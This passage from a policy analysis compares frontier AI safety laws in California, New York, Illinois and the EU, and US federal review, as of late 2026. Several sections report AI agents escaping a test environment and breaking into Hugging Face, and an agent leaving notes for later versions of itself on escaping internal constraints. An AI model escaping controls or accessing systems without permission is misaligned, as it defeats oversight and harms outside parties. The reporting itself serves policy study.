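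SB 53 gives officials no power to block or withdraw a model, even if these documents convince them that it is dangerous. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and may send them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The Attorney General can sue for civil penalties.

The restraint was deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that lawmakers who act too early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets the companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own precautions, and collects evidence for later laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, likewise treats mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that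 changes faster than detailed rules can.

This is a good argument for starting with disclosure but a weaker one for stopping there. Singer and colleagues themselves write that risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed had become "serious, documented concerns" a year later, and that the law should not be the final step.

### How the law gives a company's promises force

Under the strongest part of SB 53, a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. No law penalized Anthropic when it missed one of its own evaluation deadlines in its policy's first year, but a similar lapse under a framework published for SB 53 could now lead to court action.

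Only the Attorney General can bring the case. The statute does not define what counts as one violation, so the total penalty for a bad release is hard to predict, but the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to it. A developer in a close race would probably care more about the lawsuit and the publicity than about the penalty.

A separate rule forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exception does not cover violations of the framework itself, so a developer that honestly misread its own rules could still be liable.

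These laws attach a legal penalty to a condition that developers assess themselves, which is an improvement on the Seoul commitments. But developers still write the condition and can change it.

### Loosening a release rule on a Monday

Suppose a large developer has committed in its framework not to release a model with dangerous hacking skills until outside testers have spent two weeks trying and failing to get past the safeguards. On Monday, December 7, 2026, just after a rival releases a model, the testers get through. The company wants to release its own model that Thursday.

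If it ships with the rule still in place, it breaks its own framework, and the Attorney General can sue.

If the developer instead deletes the two-week condition on Monday, publishes the new framework on its website with a paragraph of reasons, and ships on Thursday with a transparency report that honestly summarises the failed tests, it breaches no duty in SB 53, because the framework it must follow no longer contains the condition. SB 53 requires a "justification" for a material change but doesn't define what counts as a good one, and nobody has the power to reject it.

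The deadline is looser still, because the developer has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. It could change the rule on Monday, release the model on Thursday and publish the new text as late as January 6, 2027, almost four weeks after the release. It is less clear whether this would be lawful. The company would argue that its framework changed on Monday. The Attorney General could reply that a developer must obey its published framework, so the old rule still applied on Thursday, or that leaving the old rule on the website misled the public. A well-advised company has little reason to risk this dispute, since it could easily publish the change on Monday.

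A developer could still commit a breach by breaking its own promises about how it will change its framework. SB 53 requires the framework to explain how the company revisits and updates it. If that explanation promises a month's notice or a board vote, changing the framework without it is a breach. The state can then enforce only the update procedure the company chose.

Some developers could lower their requirements without editing their frameworks. OpenAI's clause on careless rivals lets it do so if it meets certain conditions, such as acknowledging the change publicly. If the framework that binds OpenAI under SB 53 includes that clause, using it properly counts as compliance. But the conditions would also become enforceable, and OpenAI could face a penalty for using the clause in secret.

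SB 53 contains no emergency waiver. The closest equivalent is a provision near the end, which makes the act inapplicable where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If a defence contract forbade a company to publish anything about a model, the company would not have to publish the act's transparency report. The exception requires neither an emergency declaration nor public notice. It could matter in a crisis, but it would lift a disclosure requirement, not an approval requirement.

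### The first alleged breach

The first public test of SB 53 came in February 2026, when OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI released the model without them.

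OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model lacked such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report published with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxies and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led the field on benchmarks of autonomous work.

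It is hard to say who was right unless a court examines the framework's exact wording. Either way, OpenAI probably could have avoided the dispute by rewriting the sentence before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, complained that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it in time. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law requires adopting a plan of one's choice and "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it".

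The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. Developers may be complying, the office may still be investigating, or it may have chosen not to act, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

### An incident that nobody had to report

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. SB 53 did not require a report of the incident, according to KQED. Three of the law's four types of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody was hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but not during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

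OpenAI was running a hacking test with its usual safety filters switched off. The law's exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception of the developer may not fit as neatly as KQED suggests, because this test was designed to elicit hacking. Even if the exclusion did not apply, a prosecutor would have had to show deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told KQED in July that the law was strong. By September he was calling the gap in its coverage a mistake, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

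States turned to older laws instead. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated August 4, told OpenAI that it might have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection law. The letter cited press reports of warning signs, including notes an AI agent had left, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. Such general laws can punish a company after an accident, and frontier laws do not displace them.

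Newsom responded with an executive order on September 18. Moses reports that it told state agencies to speed up work on AI auditing and to recommend, by November 16, what to do about mandatory independent verification, auditors stationed inside companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting. California's existing audit laws do not require any developer to undergo an audit. Moses adds that an ordinary California bill takes effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to make it urgent, so the state would struggle to create a gate quickly during a crisis.

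### The ban that New York passed and then removed

The first version of the RAISE Act went further than SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) forbade a large developer to deploy a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or through a model committing a crime without meaningful human intervention. The ban would also have covered some internal use, because the bill defined "deploy" to include using a model, with exceptions for training, development and testing.

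This was still not a binding gate, because the law did not require approval before release and the developer made the first judgment about whether a risk was unreasonable. But the Attorney General could disagree, seek a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and ask a court for an injunction. In the Monday example, deleting the two-week condition would not have helped the company much, because the ban did not depend on the company's own policy.

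The ban also had weaknesses. "Unreasonable" is a vague word for a risk that experts can't measure well, and the state would usually have learned of a bad release only after it happened. Developers could fairly complain that they had to guess how a court would later rule. Supporters could answer that much of the law on dangerous products already works this way.

The law firm Davis Polk reports that Governor Kathy Hochul approved the act on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature pass amendments bringing it closer to California's law. Hochul signed those amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) replaces the entire original article with one that contains no ban on release. The original version was due to take effect 90 days after becoming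 law, so its ban may technically have applied for about a week in March.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | RAISE Act, amended 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Ban on risky releases | None | Yes, for unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
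| After a material change to the framework | Publish it with reasons within 30 days | Publish it; no deadline or reasons specified | Publish it with reasons within 30 days |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Injunction against the developer for breaking its safety duties | Not provided | Yes | Not provided |

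The amendments also narrowed the incidents that developers must report. The first version covered a model doing something no user had asked for, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. That would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The amended act uses California's definition.

New York kept some advantages over California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the law, must agree to any unusual schedule for internal-use reports, and can write further reporting rules. The amended act also has a provision that resembles a release gate, but the act gives the office no power to refuse a model because it is dangerous. The provision bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they have a current disclosure statement on file with the office and have paid their share of its costs. The statement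 lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year.

Within two months, Andrew Gounardes, the senator who sponsored both versions, proposed a bill to supply the missing standard. The New York State Senate's *S. 10456* (2026), introduced on May 15, would require the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". A company could then no longer loosen a rule below the minimum, but the office would not have to approve individual models.

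### Illinois and the other states

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law as close to New York's, with the same definitions, 72-hour reports and penalties of $1 million and then $3 million. The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework duty starts a year later.

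Illinois adds a compulsory yearly audit by an independent outsider, also from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its obligations, which should make it harder to quietly ignore a framework. However, Illinois does not make each release wait for a clean audit, and a yearly audit may come months after an important model is released.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. Colorado's better-known AI Act is a different kind of law, which the state replaced in May 2026 with a weaker version based on giving notice.

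### Federal attempts to override state law

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI, so far without a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026) describes the steps it has taken. Executive Order 14365, of December 11, 2025, told the US Attorney General to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal law implicitly overrides laws such as Colorado's where the two conflict.

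The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this. The order does not repeal any state law, and the task force still has to persuade a court. But legal threats can change state law without a ruling. Colorado rewrote its act while lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI were pending.

Congress could override the state laws directly, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency,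 outside auditing and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. A state law requiring approval before release does not obviously fall under any of these subjects, although a developer would surely argue that it did.

On November 19 Trahan proposed a federal "floor" instead, which would override weaker state laws but let states keep more protective ones. The bill's prospects will depend partly on the new Democratic majority in the House, which takes over in January 2027. Somebody would still have to decide which state laws are more protective, and Broadband Breakfast notes that it is unclear who would.

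## The EU AI Act: duties for general-purpose models and approval for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act requires some AI products to get outside approval before sale, which the state laws in California and New York do not, but this requirement almost never applies to frontier models. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, applies in stages, and has separate rules for general-purpose models and *high-risk systems*. Developers of general-purpose models, including the most powerful, must assess and reduce risks but do not need anyone's approval to release them. High-risk systems are AI products for sensitive uses such as hiring or policing, and they must pass a check before they reach the market. The company usually does this check itself, though an outside body does it for some products.

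The high-risk regime includes an emergency exception, as US drug law does. Nobody has needed it yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the regime through ordinary legislation, before its main duties applied to anyone.

### Which models count as a systemic risk

The strictest model duties apply to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Roughly, this is a model that is at least as capable as the most advanced models, and whose failures could spread through the many products built on it. Regulators can't observe these traits directly before people use the model, so the Act uses the amount of computing in training as a stand-in. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission is the EU's executive, and its AI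 Office supervises these models.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest amendments marked, shows that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may reject that argument. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold, for instance after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. Because of the notification deadline, the Commission may hear about a model months before release, but the notice is not an application for approval, and the developer does not have to wait for a reply.

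The threshold is becoming outdated. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the safety rules in the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, had assumed that the rules would apply to 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would cross the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it. The Commission says it is reviewing the number. A poor threshold does limited damage while crossing it triggers reports and assessments. It would do much more if every model above it needed official approval, which is one practical reason for lawmakers to hesitate over giving officials a veto.

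### Duties and fines

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has systemic risk, the developer must also test it, including by attacking it; assess and mitigate the systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft and intrusion. According to RGPD's copy of *Article 55*, the duty to assess and mitigate covers risks from the model's development as well as its sale and use.

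The duty to mitigate goes further than anything in California's SB 53. Under the EU AI Act, a developer could follow its own framework and still break the law if the Commission concluded that the framework left too much risk. In this respect the Act resembles the ban on unreasonable risk that New York passed and then removed.

The duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models released before the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

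### How the Code of Practice leaves the decision with the developer

The Act doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough. The Code's safety chapter, finished in July 2025, gives developers one way to decide, and builds on the kind of safety framework that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published.

A company that signs must define risk tiers, mostly by what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It must leave a safety margin for problems such as weak testing or users getting around the safeguards. It then decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The company promises to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable". Otherwise it must hold back or restrict the model, improve the protections and assess it again.

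This is a fairly demanding release gate, since it also covers development and internal use. But it is still self-assessed, because the signatory makes the determination and the AI Office does not approve the tiers, the margin or the conclusion. Under the Code, however, a regulator does see the signatory's reasoning.

| When | What a signatory does |
|---|---|
| Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release in the EU | Confirms its safety framework |
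| Within five business days of confirming the framework or an update | Gives the AI Office an unredacted copy |
| By the time of release | Gives the AI Office a Model Report |
| Up to 15 business days after that, if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith | Completes the report, having supplied an interim version at release |
| Within 2 to 15 days of learning that its model was involved in a serious incident | Files an initial incident report |
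| At least every six months, for its most capable models, with some exceptions | Updates the Model Report |

The Model Report is much more informative than California's transparency report. The company must justify its conclusion that the risk is acceptable, list the conditions under which that justification would fail, and explain how it reached the decision. It must include the test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports from outside evaluators. If it used no outside evaluators, it must explain why. It can redact the report only where national security law requires it. An official who reads the report could form an informed opinion of the model, but probably not before the release, because the company may submit the whole document that day.

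Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to the European Commission's signatory list (2025). Meta is the most prominent company that refused. Companies that refuse still have the same legal duties. Under *Article 55*, a developer outside the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Christoph adds that such a developer can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail.

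The Code of Practice itself states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, describes the legal effect of such codes as limited. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the main benefit of signing to be less paperwork and more legal certainty.

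### The Monday release under European rules

Suppose the developer in the California example has signed the Code. It deleted its two-week testing condition on Monday, December 7, 2026, after a failed test, and wants to release in Europe that Thursday.

A company would gain less here by deleting the condition, because the duty to mitigate systemic risk comes from the Act and applies whatever the company's framework says. The Code also requires the framework to stay at least state-of-the-art, and the company would have to disclose the failed test in its Model Report and explain why it went ahead.

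The two-week rule might also delay the release. If the rewritten framework counts as a new one, the company must wait until December 21. The company could reply that the rule appears in the Code's provisions on creating a framework, not on updating one, and that each signatory describes for itself when an update counts as confirmed. That reply is plausible, but the Code's wording doesn't settle the question.

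If the company is right, it can release on Thursday. It would give the AI Office an interim report that day and, if the Office took a favourable view, the full report in early January. The Office could then conclude that the company had broken the law, and the fine could be very large, but Europeans would already be using the model.

### The power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

The Commission's strongest tool is *Article 93* of the AI Act, which it has been able to use since August 2, 2026. Where "necessary and appropriate", it may request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Before that, it would usually use two weaker powers, which let it demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if needed.

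Although the Act calls these measures requests, a developer that refuses one faces the 3% fine. The Commission can request that a developer reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The clause on restriction and recall does not mention an evaluation, so the Commission could perhaps use it faster.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* quotes the Act's recital giving the developer the procedural rights in the EU's general product law. These normally include at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, but the authority can skip that wait if the matter is urgent. The rules on frontier models therefore contain an emergency clause, but it speeds up restrictions rather than releases.

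The Commission may also open a "structured dialogue" and make any promises the developer offers there legally binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies settle an investigation by agreeing to change their behaviour. It could prove more useful than a recall, because a developer whose two-week testing condition had been made binding could no longer drop it at will.

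### Whether the Commission can act before release

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. If it can also restrict them at that stage, it could stop a launch, but it would have to act first.

The Act's definitions make this doubtful. Making a model available means supplying it on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity (Springlex, *Article 93 Power to request measures*). Withdrawal and recall also presuppose that somebody has supplied the model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market (IAPP, *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*).

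There are arguments that the Act covers a model before its release. Developers must notify the Commission when they know that a model will cross the threshold, and must address risks that arise during development. These duties would make little sense if the law did not apply to a model until launch. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can also count as on the market when a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A developer that runs part of its European service on an unreleased model might already be covered.

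The narrower reading seems more likely for a model that nobody outside the company's research teams has used. No court has decided the question, because the Commission has not yet tried to use the power in such a case. Even on the wider reading, the power would not be a binding gate, because it does not prohibit release by default. A developer can release a model unless the Commission notices the danger, decides to intervene and finishes in time. The restriction would also cover only the EU market, so the developer could still release the model in the United States or Asia.

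### The Commission's response to Mythos

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that the EU had little power over a model its developer kept out of Europe. Anthropic announced the model, which had unusually strong hacking abilities, in early April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing.

On April 17 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission was talking with Anthropic about its models, including cybersecurity models not yet available in the EU. Citing the Code of Practice, which Anthropic had signed, he described a duty to assess risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe" (Landauro, 2026, *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*). That is a broad interpretation, though a reasonable one for a hacking model, because an attacker in another country can use it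 against a European hospital.

The Commission could not enforce any of this until August. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Regnier promising to obtain access to Mythos "if needed" once the Commission's enforcement powers began. By then Anthropic had turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI meanwhile offered the Commission access to a new model.

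On June 1, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic would admit ENISA to Project Glasswing. A month later ENISA still had no access, and MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) attributed the delay to a US export ban imposed in the meantime.

The Commission was asking for more access to the model because European institutions wanted to find their own weaknesses before attackers did. Officials in a crisis may want a dangerous model sooner for the same reason, and may be poor at enforcing a release gate even if they have one. The episode also showed how much the European institutions depended on goodwill. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) argued that the EU's and UK's approaches could together serve as a model for governments. The two are complementary,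 since the UK's AI Security Institute has no regulation to enforce, as the Code's chairs noted, but has hired leading technical experts at unusually high government salaries.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reported more than thirty recipients and said that companies risk a fine for misleading answers.

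The requests followed a summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic gained access to outside systems without permission. European rules worked better than California's in bringing one of these incidents to officials' attention. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act. The Code explicitly lists cyberattacks as serious incidents and allows five days for the initial report.

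On September 11, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict or recall models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) described this as the first time the Commission had publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with particular incidents. The Commission would not tell reporters which versions of the models were available in the EU. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

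By early December 2026 the Commission does not appear to have requested that any developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but four months is a short time to judge by. Christoph recalls that when the Commission began enforcing its law on large online platforms, it opened cases against X and others within months but imposed no fines in the first year. The companies still took the law more seriously once the cases began.

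Staffing is the more lasting problem. The regulator's power depends on acting in time, so it needs enough people to read each report as it arrives. Christoph calls the unit that oversees the riskiest models small, and cites a Pour Demain report recommending at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Code's chairs wanted 100 in the safety unit alone.

### Conformity assessment for high-risk systems

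The Act regulates high-risk systems the way the EU regulates products such as lifts and medical devices. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Before selling the system, it must complete a *conformity assessment*, a procedure for showing that the system meets legal requirements. These include risk management, good training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security.

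A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, or because its use appears on a list in the Act. The list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and justice.

In seven of the eight areas, the provider assesses its own system and documents, then signs a declaration that they comply. A company selling software that ranks job applicants, for example, needs no outside approval, though it cannot legally sell the software without the assessment.

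Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces or emotions, are the exception. A provider may assess its own biometric system only if it has fully applied the official technical standards. Otherwise it needs a certificate from a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. For regulated products, existing product law determines whether an outside body takes part.

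Where assessment by a notified body is compulsory, the rule passes all four tests of a binding gate. The provider cannot sell without a certificate, the notified body decides whether to grant it, the decision comes before the sale, and a provider that sells anyway can be fined up to 3% of turnover. The provider pays the notified body, which gives the body an incentive to please it, but the provider cannot overrule a refusal.

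### Article 46: how an authority can let a system through

Article 46 of the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 46*, provides an emergency exception to conformity assessment. A market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products already on sale, may allow a particular high-risk system onto its country's market before the assessment is complete. This requires a justified request and exceptional reasons of public security, protection of life and health, environmental protection, or protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets.

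The permission lasts for a limited period while the provider completes the assessment "without undue delay", but Article 46 sets no maximum number of days. The authority must also conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. The exception therefore postpones the formal proof and relies on the authority's judgment in the meantime, but it does not officially lower the standard, which makes it stricter than US emergency authorization for medicines.

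In an urgent situation involving public security, or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system without permission, provided they ask for it during or soon after the use. If permission is refused, they must stop immediately and discard everything the system produced. This rule is hard to apply fully, because deleting a face match does not undo an arrest that police have already made because of it.

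The authority must tell the Commission and the other member states about each permission, apart from sensitive operational details of police work. If none of them objects within 15 calendar days, the permission stands. If any of them objects, the Commission consults the country concerned and decides whether the permission was justified. If it was not, the national authority must withdraw it.

This gives other governments a say that they would not have over a US waiver. Article 46 does not require the authority to publish its decision, whereas US law does for emergency medicines, so the public might learn of a permission only if one of the governments disclosed it. Article 46 doesn't apply to regulated products such as medical devices, for which any exception has to come from the law on that product.

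### How the Digital Omnibus postponed the regime

The EU has so far relaxed the high-risk rules for everyone at once, by postponing them. Under the original Act, the duties for the eight listed areas would have started on August 2, 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus delayed the first group by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and the second by 12 months, to August 2, 2028.

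The Commission proposed the change in November 2025. Parliament adopted its position on June 16, 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, followed on June 29. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, lawmakers separated the AI amendments from a larger package and fast-tracked them to beat the August deadline. The regulation took effect on July 27, six days before that deadline.

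The official reason was that the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the necessary authorities. That is a fair reason, because a provider can't apply a standard that doesn't exist, and a company can't get a required certificate if no approved body is ready to issue it. The Omnibus also tightened some rules by banning AI systems for making non-consensual sexual images and giving the AI Office new inspection powers.

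The postponement nonetheless allowed far more systems onto the market without an assessment than Article 46 could have. The Omnibus covered every high-risk system in 27 countries without any official having to consider whether one was safe, whereas an Article 46 permission covers one system in one country and requires an official to find a reason for it. The Omnibus also increased the number of systems that may never need an assessment, because those already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030.

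The Omnibus postponed the sections of the Act that define high-risk systems and set their requirements, but not the section containing Article 46. The exception in Article 46 has therefore formally applied since August 2, 2026, more than a year before the duty it can suspend takes effect.

Changing the dates by legislation took eight months from proposal to law. That would be too slow for a sudden war but is quick enough for a long commercial race. The proposal, the votes and the new dates were all public, but the change looked like an adjustment to a timetable, which attracts less alarm than an official exempting a named product.

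### Whether a frontier model ever needs this approval

The high-risk rules apply to AI systems with particular uses, not to models by themselves. A developer turns a model into a system by adding components such as a user interface. A chat assistant is a general-purpose system, and its developer does not normally intend it for any of those uses.

If another company adapts the assistant to rank job applicants, that company becomes the provider of the new high-risk system and must do the assessment. The amended Article 25 requires the original developer to help, for instance with documents and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. It seems the developer could do this with a sentence in its terms of use.

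A frontier developer that sells its own hiring tool becomes the provider of a high-risk system, but it assesses itself. It would need outside approval only in a field such as biometrics. If it built an emotion-recognition system on its own model and did not fully apply the standards, the Omnibus would make the AI Office responsible for assessing the system before sale, and the Office would delegate the work to a notified body. From December 2027, this will be a rare case in which a frontier developer needs European approval, though few people would list such a product among the dangers of frontier AI.

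The assessment would also address the wrong danger. It would check whether the product recognised emotions accurately, kept proper records and allowed a human to intervene, but not whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon. That risk falls under the rules for general-purpose models, which leave the decision to the developer.

A government that wanted a frontier model for a war would not need to invoke Article 46 either, because the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

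## The US voluntary review and the releases of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

No US federal statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model. In June 2026, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to about 20 companies for thirteen days because White House officials asked it to. The request came about three weeks after President Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing scheme. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, also went through a government review, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described as voluntary.

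### A reporting duty that lasted fifteen months

The federal government once legally required frontier developers to report test results. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, imposed the requirement under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. The results had to cover whether users could trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Republicans and the industry called this an overreach, and Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

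Ending the duty did not take a veto away from officials, but the government lost a source of evidence. When officials and Anthropic disagreed in June 2026 about how serious a weakness in the company's safeguards was, they had no agreed scale for grading such weaknesses. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that a shared scale might have avoided the export controls that followed. The Biden order would not have supplied a scale by itself, but it would have given officials more test results to build one from.

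### Testing by agreement

The other source of evidence was voluntary. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after their public release. NIST's testing body is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for publication of the results and did not include every frontier developer.

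CAISI reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and renegotiated its two older ones to fit the Trump administration's AI plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials were not blocking releases under these agreements, but their reviews could influence how and when a model came out (Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*).

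CAISI has an operating budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do what the administration's own plan asks of it. In June a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) mentioned reports that someone had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. A tester with no veto can still embarrass a developer by publishing a bad result. If the reports were accurate, CAISI lost that influence.

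### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The administration was divided over how restrictive and how mandatory a testing scheme should be, which delayed a new order for weeks, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. Trump left a draft unsigned on May 21. A paper from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, describes the order signed on June 2 as a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump had withdrawn. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported in May that the testing would be voluntary and might involve the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. The signed order kept both features, so Trump's cuts probably did not include a general duty to submit models for testing.

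Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up the review. It has three parts:

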